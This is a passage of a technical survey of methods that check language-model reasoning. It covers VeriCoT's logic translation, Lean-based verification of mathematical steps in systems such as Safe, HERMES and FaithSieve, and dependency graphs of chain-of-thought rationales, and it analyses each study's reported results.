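The starting figures are strikingly low for explanations written by people. Human explanations do leave things out, but Quan and colleagues found that syntax errors in the translation were often a cause too. The choice of translator also greatly affected how many explanations the system could refine. When Llama 2 70B did every step, the system successfully refined 7% of the e-SNLI explanations. This rose to 65% when GPT-4 took over only the translation. A later system, in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI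 Explanations* (2025), gives the translator information about sentence structure. On QASC it needed an average of 3.0 rounds of rewriting, compared with 4.31 for Explanation-Refiner.

Because the explanation supplies the axioms, a successful proof doesn't show that the explanation is true. One rewritten explanation included "All tetrapods are defined to have four limbs", which is false because snakes are tetrapods and don't have four limbs. Human reviewers found factual errors in 1.82% of GPT-4's refined QASC explanations and none in its refined explanations for the other two datasets. They also found a few explanations that passed just by restating the premise and hypothesis.

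This approach suits short explanations better than rationales, which usually state the answer at the end. If all four sentences about Ana's library card were axioms, the last one alone would prove the answer, and the reversed rule would make no difference. VeriCoT has to derive each sentence, so it at least looks for support for the reversed rule. FoVer, which Pei and colleagues published in the journal TACL in 2025, also translates natural-language reasoning into first-order logic to verify it.

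### What a pass predicts about the answer

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 400 questions from ProofWriter, 340 from BioASQ and 367 from SARA. The pass rate is the share of rationales in which every step passed. Precision is the share of passing rationales with the right final answer. Task accuracy is the share of all rationales with the right final answer.

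These figures also determine how often the answer was right when the rationale did *not* pass. If r is the pass rate, q is the precision and a is the task accuracy, then passing rationales with right answers make up rq of the total. The accuracy among the rest is

(a − rq) / (1 − r).

For ProofWriter, this is (0.758 − 0.452 × 0.941) / (1 − 0.452), or about 0.61.

| Dataset | Pass rate | Task accuracy | Accuracy if passed (precision) | Accuracy if not passed |
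|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | about 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | about 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | about 79% |

On ProofWriter, a pass is good evidence that the answer is right, and a failure is a reason to doubt it. On SARA and BioASQ, a failure is very weak evidence that the answer is wrong, mainly because most rationales fail. Even if every SARA rationale that passed had given the right answer, those that failed would still have been right about 76% of the time. On BioASQ, the check rejected nearly four in five of the wrong answers, but also about three in four of the right ones.

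A pass isn't very informative on these two datasets either. Only about 86 BioASQ and 56 SARA rationales passed, so the accuracy differences of 4 and 8 points could be due to chance. Feng and colleagues call VeriCoT a strong predictor of correct answers, but their results clearly support this only for ProofWriter, which has the simplest language of the three.

Pass rates are low partly because a single bad step makes the whole rationale fail. If a SARA rationale had five steps that failed independently, a pass rate of 15.2% would mean that about 69% of individual steps passed.

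The figures also don't measure how well VeriCoT finds faulty reasoning, which is its main purpose. The rationale about the mouse counts as a failed check on a right answer, although VeriCoT correctly flagged the false remark. A rationale that reached the right answer through a bad step and passed would count as a success. To measure how well VeriCoT detects bad steps, the researchers would need people to label the individual steps.

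Feng and colleagues compared VeriCoT with three other methods. For Explanation-Refiner, they used the steps as the explanation, the question as the given sentence and the model's answer as the conclusion. A simpler method, direct translation, splits and translates the rationale in one go. It requires entailment only for inferences, while statements of fact just have to be consistent with the rest. The last method is VeriCoT without premise generation, using the same rules as direct translation. Each cell gives the pass rate, then the precision:

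| Method | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCoT | 45.2%, 94.1% | 25.3%, 84.3% | 15.2%, 87.0% |
| VeriCoT without premise generation | 3.3%, 100% | 2.9%, 57.1% | 0.6%, 50.0% |
| Direct translation | 10.0%, 96.1% | 5.9%, 72.2% | 4.8%, 94.1% |
| Explanation-Refiner | 14.8%, 83.3% | 1.5%, 80.0% | 6.8%, 92.0% |

VeriCoT passed far more rationales than the other methods on every dataset. Other methods sometimes had higher precision, but many of their figures are based on only a few rationales. For example, the 50.0% for SARA without premise generation comes from about two rationales, and Explanation-Refiner's 80.0% for BioASQ comes from about five.

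### Premises that support a step, and premises that rescue it

Without premise generation, VeriCoT passed almost nothing, so nearly all its coverage depends on premises that a language model adds. These premises can be useful to a reader. In the example about Charlie, VeriCoT lists a rule about age that the rationale relies on but never states, and labels it as common sense. Feng and colleagues argue that users can then focus on whether the listed assumptions are acceptable instead of searching for hidden ones.

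The premise generator is shown the step it has to support, so it may simply restate that step as a premise. The restatement will always entail the step. Z3 discards such a premise only if it contradicts the store, and a step that reaches this stage has already passed the contradiction test, so the solver can't prevent this circular justification.

In the first step about Charlie, the premise repeats the step, but this is harmless because the question contains the same information. Repetition is more of a problem in the case of Alice and Bob, where one step claimed that the section covers all agricultural labor. The generator supplied the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labor, which has the same formula as the step, and labeled it as common sense. The step passed, even though whether a statute covers everyone in a category is a legal question, not a matter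 of common sense. A similar premise appeared in the corrected version.

The rationale about Ana could pass in the same way. The given facts neither entail nor contradict its third sentence, "Everyone with a library card is a student", so the generator could add a common-sense premise that entails it, "Only students can get library cards". The final sentence would then pass because the original facts entail it. A careful reader could still find the false assumption in the list of premises, but someone who looked only at the verdict would not.

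The optional judge is meant to catch such premises. Feng and colleagues report these scores for premise quality:

| Premises | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the source: supported by it | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| From common sense: acceptable | 90.5% | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| From common sense: necessary for the step | 77.4% | 81.1% | 77.0% |

A language model produced all these scores. The paper names only Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model that runs VeriCoT, so the judge may be the same model that wrote the premises and could miss its own mistakes. Even if the scores are accurate, three commonsense premises in a SARA rationale would all be acceptable only 59% of the time, assuming each had an independent 83.9% chance of being acceptable. Unnecessary premises can also cause problems, because they stay in the store and might support or contradict a later step.

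Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, deal with part of this problem by translating the rules in advance, with optional human guidance. Because the rules are fixed, the system can't invent one to suit a particular step. Their method can also translate a statement several times and compare the results. Translating rules in advance works well for something like a benefits policy, but not for questions where nobody can list the relevant knowledge beforehand.

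### Using the reports to correct and train models

Feng and colleagues also gave the model the failure reports and asked it to revise its reasoning. The pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 33.4% on BioASQ and from 15.2% to 25.2% on SARA. Task accuracy hardly changed, falling from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 points on SARA. Some revisions improve the reasoning, such as dropping the false remark about which animals eat each other, but others only make the text easier to translate, such as dropping the caveat about jurisdiction.

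The researchers then used VeriCoT to choose training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it on about 1,200 of Claude's rationales, either selected at random or limited to those that passed VeriCoT's check. With the passing rationales, accuracy was 79.7% on BioASQ and 51.1% on ProofWriter, compared with 78.5% and 47.3% for the random selection. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger share of right answers among rationales that pass. The method could therefore be useful when there is no answer key for filtering rationales.

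Further training on about 900 pairs, each with one passing and one failing rationale, raised the pass rate by 3.9 points on BioASQ and 4.6 on ProofWriter, but changed accuracy by less than one point on either. In the ICLR version, Feng and colleagues also tried a very short run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Rewarding both right answers and VeriCoT passes gave accuracy 1.4 points higher on BioASQ and 1.0 higher on ProofWriter than rewarding right answers alone. One point is only three or four questions in these tests, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

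## Mathematical solutions checked step by step in Lean

VeriCoT has to create a vocabulary for every text it translates and often has to supply premises. Translating mathematics requires less of this work because mathematical terms have fixed definitions and much of the subject is already formalized. Several systems therefore check models' mathematical solutions in Lean, the proof assistant that Kim and colleagues used for logic problems.

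### What Lean guarantees

To prove a theorem in Lean, a person or program states it in Lean's formal language, then builds a proof with commands called tactics. The proof state at each point lists the available assumptions and the remaining goals. A tactic may finish a goal, split it into cases or replace it with a simpler one, often by applying a theorem from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Once no goals remain, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished proof.

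A Lean proof can come from any source, even a language model's guesswork, because the kernel rejects any proof with an invalid inference. Unless the kernel has a bug, an accepted proof shows that the conclusion of the formal statement follows from its assumptions. The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement accurately translates the original one.

### A step that divides by zero

Suppose a problem asks for the largest number x such that x² = 3x, and a model writes:

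> Divide both sides by x to get x = 3. So the largest solution is 3.

The answer is right, but the first sentence is wrong because x could also be 0. As a Lean statement in plain notation, the step is:

theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : x² = 3·x) : x = 3

This says that for every real number x, if x² = 3x (an assumption named h), then x = 3. The obvious proof uses a Mathlib theorem that cancels x from both sides, but only if x is not zero. Applying it leaves one goal:

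h : x² = 3·x ⊢ x ≠ 0

The symbol ⊢ separates the assumptions from the goal. The proof stops here because h is also true when x is 0. Factoring doesn't help, because it gives the two cases x = 0 and x = 3, and in the first case the goal becomes 0 = 3, which is false.

The division would pass because Lean defines any number divided by 0 as 0, so x²/x = 3x/x follows from h for every x. The mistake appears only at the step that simplifies 3x/x to 3.

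A prover that worked on the whole problem would miss the mistake, because it could show by factoring that 3 is the largest solution without using the model's step. In the same way, a solver given only the facts about Ana would miss the reversed rule. Theorems about single steps are also easier to prove than a theorem about the whole problem, but there are many more of them to translate.

### Safe: choosing between solutions

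Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, used Lean to pick the best of five solutions that a model wrote to the same problem. Safe handles each solution as follows:

1. A language model splits the solution into steps without correcting it.
2. GPT-4o reads the question, the earlier steps and the step to be checked. It either decides that the step needs no check or writes a Lean theorem that would support it. Its instructions require a theorem for every numerical operation. It has up to three tries to produce valid Lean.
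3. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, makes up to 16 attempts to prove the theorem.
4. The step receives one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved.
5. A very small neural network turns the sequence of states into a score between 0 and 1. It learned to do this from about 2,000 solutions whose final answers were known to be right or wrong.
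6. Safe combines this score, by weighted multiplication, with one from a process reward model, which reads the text and estimates whether the steps will lead to the right answer. The solution with the highest combined score wins.

The small network doesn't take the text as input, so it gives the same score to two solutions with the same sequence of states. A step that Lean can't prove lowers the score but doesn't rule the solution out.

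Liu and colleagues tested four models on GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder school mathematics) and CollegeMath. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH-500:

| How the answer was chosen | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeekMath 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 26.1 | 49.1 | 40.8 | 76.9 |
| Most common of five answers | 24.8 | 50.5 | 39.3 | 78.9 |
| Lean states alone | 33.0 | 55.1 | 48.2 | 78.9 |
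| Best single reward model | 34.7 | 58.1 | 49.7 | 79.8 |
| Best pair of reward models | 35.6 | 59.6 | 50.1 | 79.8 |
| Safe | 36.3 | 60.0 | 52.4 | 80.4 |
| At least one of five correct | 48.9 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 87.8 |

Safe also did best in seven of the eight tests on the other two datasets. The exception was GPT-4o on CollegeMath, where a reward model scored 74.7% and Safe 74.2%. On GSM8K, Safe led the best reward model by at most one point.

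The Lean states on their own raised Llama 3.1's accuracy by six points, so they contain useful information. But Safe combines two scores, so the fairest comparison is with a pair of reward models, which it beat by 0.4 to 2.3 points, or roughly 2 to 12 problems out of 500. Safe also needs about four to eight times as many model queries as a process reward model.

The lead is small partly because the states are only weakly related to whether a solution is right. Liu and colleagues ran the method on 43,652 steps from Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 other problems. GPT-4o produced valid Lean for 30,809 of them, or 70.6% (the paper reports 72.2%). The prover then proved 81.2% of these theorems, or about 57% of all the steps. Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved ones. Some proved steps are bound to come from wrong solutions,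 because a wrong solution can contain many correct steps.

### Theorem Prover as a Judge: filtering training data

In *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025) used Lean to sort solutions for training smaller models. Two versions of GPT-4o solved questions written by a model, and GPT-4o translated the solutions into Lean. A solution counted as *verified* if Lean validated every step, *false* if it refuted any step, and *error* if the code did not run. After an error, GPT-4o received the error message and tried again, up to five times. With these retries, the share of translations that ran rose from 60% to 87%.

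The researchers checked 54 verdicts by hand. Of the 37 solutions that the Lean method accepted, 5 were wrong. The model o1-mini, judging without Lean, also accepted 37, and 12 of those were wrong. The comparison is only rough because the paper's two tables give different counts of correct solutions among the 54 (35 and 32).

Training Llama 3.1 8B on the 3,508 resulting examples to prefer verified solutions to rejected ones raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 82.38% to 83.75%. Training it only on the verified solutions lowered its accuracy to 81.55%.

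### Unproved steps and refuted steps

A proof shows that the formal statement is true, but a prover's failure to find one has at least three possible explanations: the step is false, the prover is too weak, or the translation is bad. Safe's "not proved" state covers all three.

Trying to prove the negation as well, as Kim and colleagues did for logic problems, can separate out some of the false steps. The division step says that *every* x with x² = 3x equals 3, so its negation is:

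∃x (x² = 3x ∧ x ≠ 3)

The value x = 0 proves this, and Lean can check it. The step is then *refuted* rather than unproved. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call the result inconclusive if the prover finds neither a proof nor a refutation.

A refutation also applies only to the formal statement. If x were the side length of a square, it would be positive, and dividing by x would be valid. But if the translator left out "x > 0", x = 0 would refute the formal statement even though the step was correct. Conversely, adding "x ≠ 0" to the original problem would make the wrong step provable.

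A failed Lean check doesn't always mean the mathematics is wrong. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs in which each English sentence came with its own piece of Lean, without letting them see Lean's response. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed a sample without knowing the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. In many cases only the Lean was wrong, for instance because it applied a library theorem whose conditions didn't hold. The reviewer was a language model, so it may have missed some real errors, but the difference between the two rates of disagreement is large.

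The researchers removed the failures that a second model attributed to the Lean code and used the remaining proofs to train small models to check English proofs without Lean. On a test set built the same way, a model with 4 billion parameters labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of proofs, up from 48.2% before training. Training it on human labels instead gave 60.3%. On ProcessBench, where people had labelled the errors, training on human labels gave a higher score than training on Lean labels (83.0 against 74.9). The Lean labels were still noisy, since the reviewer had judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in each of the two largest classes that the researchers kept.

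### Newer systems that try both directions

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025; published at ICML 2026) lets a model request a check of a reasoning step while it is still solving the problem. HERMES translates the step into Lean, translates it back into English to see whether the meaning has changed, and tries to prove the statement and its negation at the same time. It then reports to the model that the step was proved, that it was refuted, or that the check failed. If the check failed, the model can continue cautiously, check the step itself or try another approach. HERMES stores proved steps and can use them as assumptions in later checks.

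These are the percentages of correct answers for DeepSeek-V3.2. AIME is a competition with 30 problems a year, and HARDMath2 is a harder collection:

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | CollegeMath | HARDMath2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 95.8 | 50.0 | 79.8 | 25.6 |
| Safe, best of five | 96.2 | 56.7 | 80.0 | 28.9 |
| Safe with HERMES's prover and translator | 96.6 | 60.0 | 80.1 | 30.3 |
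| HERMES, single solution | 98.4 | 70.0 | 83.3 | 33.6 |

A stronger prover and translator helped Safe only a little. HERMES did better with the same components, probably because the model could act on a verdict before building on a bad step. The prover still matters. When HERMES used only Lean's built-in solvers, the older DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on AIME fell from 66.7% to 50.0%, a difference of five problems.

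*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for the first wrong step in a finished proof. The system breaks each step into smaller inferences and selects the suspicious ones. It tries to prove those that seem right and refute those that seem wrong. If it finds nothing within ten minutes, it records the result as inconclusive rather than as evidence of an error.

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 olympiad-style proofs that GPT-4o had written and mathematics PhD students had marked. Running on GPT-5.4, FaithSieve gave the right verdict, either the first wrong step or "correct", for 81.43% of the proofs, compared with 72.29% when GPT-5.4 read them directly. Each method accepted 8 of the 197 faulty proofs, but FaithSieve wrongly flagged only 14 of the 153 correct ones, compared with 33 for direct reading, and it located the first error more often. It used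 about 137 times as many tokens as direct reading.

Both the Lean checks and the smaller inferences contributed to accuracy. Accuracy was 73.43% without the Lean checks and 60.86% with them but without the smaller inferences, which was worse than direct reading.

A Lean proof that a step is wrong does not verify the correction offered with it. In one example, a solution had concluded from 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 that a = 4/3, and FaithSieve proved in Lean that a ≠ 4/3. The paper's explanation gives 4/5 as the correct value, but Lean did not check that, and it is also wrong. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5.

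*Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one judge to compare the Lean statement with the original problem and another to decide whether a failed proof needs new mathematics or just a repair to the Lean code. With K2-Horizon-7B, a small open model, the system solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system produces a Lean proof of the answer, but this doesn't show that every step of the informal reasoning was right.

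### What suits Lean and what resists it

Mathlib defines terms such as "prime", so the translator can use its definition, and the prover can use both the definition and the library's theorems about primes. VeriCoT has no such resource for a word like "qualifies". But Mathlib covers some subjects much better than others. Ospanov and colleagues report more than 56,000 entries for algebra, compared with about 7,500 for combinatorics, 6,500 for number theory and 5,800 for geometry. For each of two datasets, MATH-500 and AIME, they examined 50 steps that HERMES could neither prove nor refute. Geometry accounted for 16 of the MATH-500 steps and 14 of the AIME steps, compared with 1 and 6 in equally large samples of successful steps.

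Diagrams make some solutions harder to translate into Lean. A figure may show that point D lies between B and C, but Lean needs this as an explicit assumption. Wang and colleagues limited their olympiad set to algebra and number theory, and note that a failure in geometry or combinatorics may reflect how someone encoded the problem.

**"Without loss of generality"** is a claim about the argument as a whole. "Without loss of generality, let a ≤ b" is sound if swapping a and b leaves the problem unchanged. Translating a ≤ b as a goal produces a false statement, while translating it as an assumption leaves the symmetry unchecked. A proper Lean proof has to show that the case b ≤ a reduces to the case a ≤ b.

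Lean mostly doesn't check the **choice of strategy**. "Let's substitute y = x²" is neither true nor false, and a series of valid steps can fail to reach the intended conclusion, as happened in InstructGPT's proofs in PrOntoQA. A teacher may also reject a valid step for skipping too much. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for checking students' proofs that can warn about large jumps even when Lean has verified them.

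**Modelling a word problem** may be the most serious gap for everyday use, because the formal statement can include the model's interpretation as an assumption. In an example from Safe, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solution gives the original price as $36. The Lean theorem assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price and proves the answer from that. If the model had misread "60% off" as "60% of the original price", the translator could have written 0.6, and Lean would have accepted an original price of $24.

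## Long rationales as graphs of linked steps

Developers train reasoning models to write long rationales before answering. A solver can't check many of the sentences in these rationales because they make no claim, such as plans ("let me try the average speed") and doubts ("wait, is that correct?"). The models also abandon approaches and go back over earlier results. In *REASONINGFLOW*, Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) labelled 30 such rationales by hand and found that 24.0% of the pieces were plans and 4.9% were reflections such as doubts.

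Even the claims cause problems, because the model may later retract them. If it writes x = 3 and then corrects this to x = 4, a checker that stores both equations has contradictory premises, from which any conclusion follows.

A dependency graph leaves the steps in ordinary language and records only which earlier steps each one relies on. A program can then find steps that never contribute to the answer, or trace which later steps rely on a mistaken one. The links don't show whether a step follows from the steps it relies on.

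### Building the graph

Most systems build the graph by cutting the text into steps, labeling each step or link by its role, and then deciding which earlier steps each step relies on. A language model usually does the last part.

The most exact definition of "relies on" comes from Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. Let q be the question and A₁, …, Aₙ the steps. For a set S of earlier steps, q; S ⊢ Aᵢ means that Aᵢ is locally derivable from the question and the steps in S. The support of Aᵢ, written σ(Aᵢ), is a set S that meets two conditions:

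- S is sufficient: q; S ⊢ Aᵢ.
- S is minimal: no smaller set contained in S is also sufficient.

The graph has an edge from every step in σ(Aᵢ) to Aᵢ, and the final answer gets its support in the same way.

Suppose a train leaves at 9:00 and has to cover 180 km at 60 km/h, with one 20-minute stop on the way. The question is when it arrives, and the right answer is 12:20. A model writes six steps:

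| Step | Text | Relies on | Leads to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Covering 180 km at 60 km/h takes 3 hours. | the question | yes |
| 2 | Let me try the average speed. With the stop it is 54 km/h, but that doesn't help. | 1 | no |
| 3 | Without the stop, the train would arrive at 12:00. | 1 | yes |
| 4 | Trains usually make up 5 minutes of a stop. | nothing | yes |
| 5 | So the stop delays the train by 15 minutes. | 4 | yes |
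| 6 | The train arrives at 12:15. | 3 and 5 | yes |

The edges traced back from step 6 lead to every earlier step except step 2, the abandoned branch. The edges traced forward from step 4 lead to steps 5 and 6, so a mistake in step 4 affects the answer but not step 3.

The definition doesn't cover step 4. Nothing in the question or the earlier steps supports it, so no set S is sufficient and σ(A₄) doesn't exist. The prompt Liu, Zhang and Lei give to the extracting model has no label for this case. It allows an empty list when a step follows from the question, from general knowledge, or from information the step itself introduces. Step 4 introduces its own information, so it would probably get an empty list, like step 1. To report missing support, a checker needs another label, such as VeriCoT's "ungrounded".

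The word "locally" matters because the question alone entails that the train would arrive at 12:00 without the stop. If derivations could be any length, step 3 wouldn't need step 1, and most correct steps in a mathematics problem would have no support. To avoid this, the prompt instructs the model to include an earlier step whenever a later one reuses its result.

A step can also have more than one minimal support. Suppose the model had confirmed, before step 3, that 180 km takes 180 minutes at 1 km a minute. Either calculation would then support step 3, but the definition selects only one, so the other would look like unused work. A useful re-check can therefore look the same as an abandoned branch in the graph.

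### Where one step ends and the next begins

Where a program divides the rationale into steps can change the result even when the words stay the same. If it joins steps 1 and 2, the abandoned branch disappears, because the joined step leads to the answer. If it also joins steps 4 and 5, the invented 5 minutes loses its own node and becomes part of a step that correctly uses the 20 minutes in the question. Unused steps fall from one of six to none of four.

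In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) split each rationale into steps at words such as "therefore", "however" and "wait", and merged pieces shorter than 100 characters. On 545 rationales, 91.5% of the resulting steps matched the way GPT-5 Mini divided the text. GPT-5 Mini would have split nearly all the others further. The researchers also tried several ways of grouping sentences by meaning, but the boundaries were too unstable to use.

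*Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) splits the rationale at blank lines, then uses a language model to group the pieces into larger steps. Because the model may group them differently each time, the researchers sample several groupings and keep the one with the best combined score for similarity within steps, difference between neighbouring steps, and typical step length. This makes the choice systematic, but a high score doesn't show that the boundaries match the argument.

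Liu, Zhang and Lei avoid most of the segmentation problem by making models write numbered steps, each with a subgoal, reasoning and a result. They also let Qwen3-30B write freely on MATH problems and had another model divide the text into steps. Earlier steps that the graph left unlinked accounted for 27.8% of the model's measured reliance on its own reasoning in the free text and 17.7% in the fixed format. The two formats also differed in wording, so segmentation may explain only part of the difference.

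### Labels for plans, doubts and re-checks

ReasoningFlow has eight labels for pieces of the model's text: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection and conclusion. It has 14 labels for links, in three groups:

| Group | What the links show | Share of links |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | what prompted a plan, its parts, the next plan or an alternative, and the start of a re-check | 21.7% |
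| Reasoning | premise and conclusion, plan and execution, general and specific, restatement, correction | 69.9% |
| Evaluation | whether a later piece supports, refutes or doubts an earlier one | 8.3% |

Premise-to-conclusion links, the only kind that an entailment test could use, made up 41.0% of the total. The assumption label also marks where a supposition begins, information that a checker needs for proofs by contradiction.

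In ReasoningFlow, a step's links must include whatever its pronouns and symbols refer to, so that a reader can judge the step from the linked pieces alone. The links are therefore broader than the minimal supports of Liu, Zhang and Lei, which include only what a derivation needs.

Some kinds of reasoning appear as small patterns in the graph. A re-check has three pieces: a result X, a plan Y to verify X, and a later piece Z that Y leads to and supports or refutes X. In a proof by contradiction, an assumption leads through a series of conclusions to one that refutes the assumption. Lee and colleagues wrote a program that finds such patterns in the labelled graphs.

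One of their examples shows that a pattern can be identified correctly and still reveal little about the quality of the reasoning. The question was what frequency an observer hears when a source of 500 Hz sound approaches at 0.6 times the speed of light. The model applied a relativistic formula and got 1,000 Hz. It then set out to double-check the formula, restated the version it had just used, and concluded that the result should be correct. The search program correctly identifies this as a re-check that supports the result.

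However, remembering the same formula twice adds no evidence. The formula is also meant for light in a vacuum, and an object moving that fast through air would outrun its own sound. The graph shows that the model checked its work but doesn't show that the check was worthless.

All 30 rationales came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, and had 44 pieces on average. Lee and colleagues did the labelling themselves, and the first version of the paper gives no figure for agreement between annotators. They suggested using the graphs to check validity and to shorten rationales, but did not test either use.

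### Judging each step with its premises

Premise-augmented reasoning chains (PARC) use the links between steps to find errors in mathematical solutions. Mukherjee and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ReasoningFlow, introduced the method in 2025. A language model first identifies the earlier steps that each step relies on as premises. A model then judges whether the step is correct given those premises.

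In the train example, the judge should reject step 4, because neither the question nor an earlier step supports it. It should accept step 5, because 20 − 5 = 15, and it should also accept step 6. A program can then follow the links from step 4 and mark steps 5 and 6 as sound steps that inherit an error, like the propagation errors in *Faith and Fate*. A judge that reads the whole rationale at once might reject step 6 because 12:15 is wrong, which would hide where the mistake began.

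Mukherjee and colleagues found that judging steps under their premises raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points, and that even open models could identify 90% of the premises. Missing one premise can still cause a false alarm by making a sound step look unjustified. If a step has two premises and a model has an independent 90% chance of finding each, it finds both only 81% of the time. Lee and colleagues object that earlier systems of this kind, including PARC, relied entirely on language models for their labels and covered only links between premises and conclusions.

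The judge can read text that no solver can, but it may also accept a bad inference that merely looks familiar.

### Predicting the answer from the shape of the graph

Banfi and colleagues built a system called CoT2Graph to test whether the structure of a rationale, without its words, indicates whether the answer is right. They used rationales from three open models, MiMo-7B-RL and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. The questions came from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

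After cutting a rationale into steps, CoT2Graph works as follows:

1. Llama 3.1 8B compares each step with every later one. It labels the link as inference, background, observation, reflection on the reasoning, repetition or none, and rates its strength from 0 to 10.
2. A program merges steps that repeat each other.
3. A graph neural network, which combines information from linked nodes, predicts whether the final answer is right. It receives the position of each step, the number of links, and their types and strengths, but no text.

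These are the percentages of correct predictions on GPQA, compared with a method that uses only the length of the rationale and with LCoT2Tree, an earlier method that arranges the steps in a tree:

| Model that wrote the rationales | Length only | Tree | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 65.9 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 57.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| MiMo 7B | 61.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |

The graph did best for all three models, but its lead over the tree was at most 2.5 points. For DeepSeek 7B, the graph's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across different splits of the data, each with 100 test rationales. The tests of individual ingredients also look noisy, because hiding the label "inference" lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, while replacing all the link labels with a constant lowered it by only 4.4.

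The structure was more useful for choosing between answers. DeepSeek 7B answered each MMLU-Pro question five times, and its answers were right 43.2% of the time on average. Picking the rationale with the best graph score raised accuracy to 54.5%, 2.9 points above the best method without a graph. Picking a correct answer whenever at least one of the five was correct would have given 68.3%.

**Overloaded synthesis steps.** The researchers used a program to estimate which nodes the network's prediction depended on most. When the network correctly predicted that the answer was right, these nodes were mainly in the first 20 to 25% of the rationale, where the model planned and divided up the problem. When it correctly predicted that the answer was wrong, they were nearer the middle and tended to have many incoming links. Banfi and colleagues describe these as synthesis steps, where the model tries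 to combine too many lines of reasoning at once.

A second program tries to visit each step only after all the steps it relies on. If it gets stuck, it removes the weakest blocking link and counts a dependency violation. Violations were about 7 percentage points more common at steps that GPT-5 Mini had labeled partly or wholly wrong than at correct steps.

This result may partly reflect models returning to steps that seem doubtful. Llama only links earlier steps to later ones, so the original order can't violate those links. Violations arise because the program merges repeated steps. Suppose the train rationale had a seventh step, "Check: from 9:00 to 12:00 is 3 hours." This repeats step 1 but relies on step 3, which relies on step 1. Merging steps 1 and 7 creates a cycle, and the program counts a violation even though the model only checked its work.

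Banfi and colleagues report that, on average, 49.0% of steps were inefficient and 6.6% were useful verification or exploration. They attribute the inefficiency partly to poorly ordered steps. But their program first deletes the steps that GPT-5 Mini labelled redundant or irrelevant, then visits each remaining step exactly once, so its path has the same length in any order. Once repeated steps are merged, the 49.0% depends only on GPT-5 Mini's labels.

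### Whether the links are right

To test Llama's labels, Banfi and colleagues compared 95 of them with the majority vote of three annotators: one author, an outside person and a Claude model. Llama agreed with the majority on 85.3% of the labels. Corrected for chance agreement, this gives a Cohen's κ of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The two human annotators agreed with each other on 84.2%, so Llama did about as well as could be expected on this sample.

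The sample contained similar numbers of most labels, whereas a real rationale probably has far more unrelated pairs than related ones. Llama called 19 of the 95 pairs unrelated, and the majority disagreed on 3 of these. A rationale with 62 steps, the average for DeepSeek 7B on GPQA, has 1,891 pairs. If Llama called 1,500 of them unrelated and was wrong at the same rate, it would miss about 240 links. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but a small error rate per pair can add up to many errors in one graph. The sample included only one pair that Llama labelled as a repetition, even though the merging and the violations depend on that label.

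Liu, Zhang and Lei had three models extract links from the same rationales and compared the resulting graphs with an F1 score, which penalizes both missing and extra links and is 1 when two graphs match exactly. The scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.95. This shows that the results don't depend much on which model extracts the links, but the links could still be wrong, because all three models followed the same prompt and could make the same mistakes.

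A more direct test needs graphs whose correct links are already known. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, used 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, a collection in which each question comes with sub-questions, their answers and the correct links. They gave models less help in each of three settings. In the first, the models received the sub-questions and their answers and only had to add the links. In the second, they also had to answer the sub-questions and cite evidence. In the third, they had to build the whole graph from the original question and some paragraphs of text. The scores run from 0 to 1:

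| Model | Links, with steps and answers given (F1) | Answers to given sub-questions (F1) | Correct links recovered when building the whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.797 | 0.386 | 0.344 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.899 | 0.625 | 0.612 |
| GPT-5 | 0.986 | 0.468 | 0.809 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.994 | 0.697 | 0.890 |

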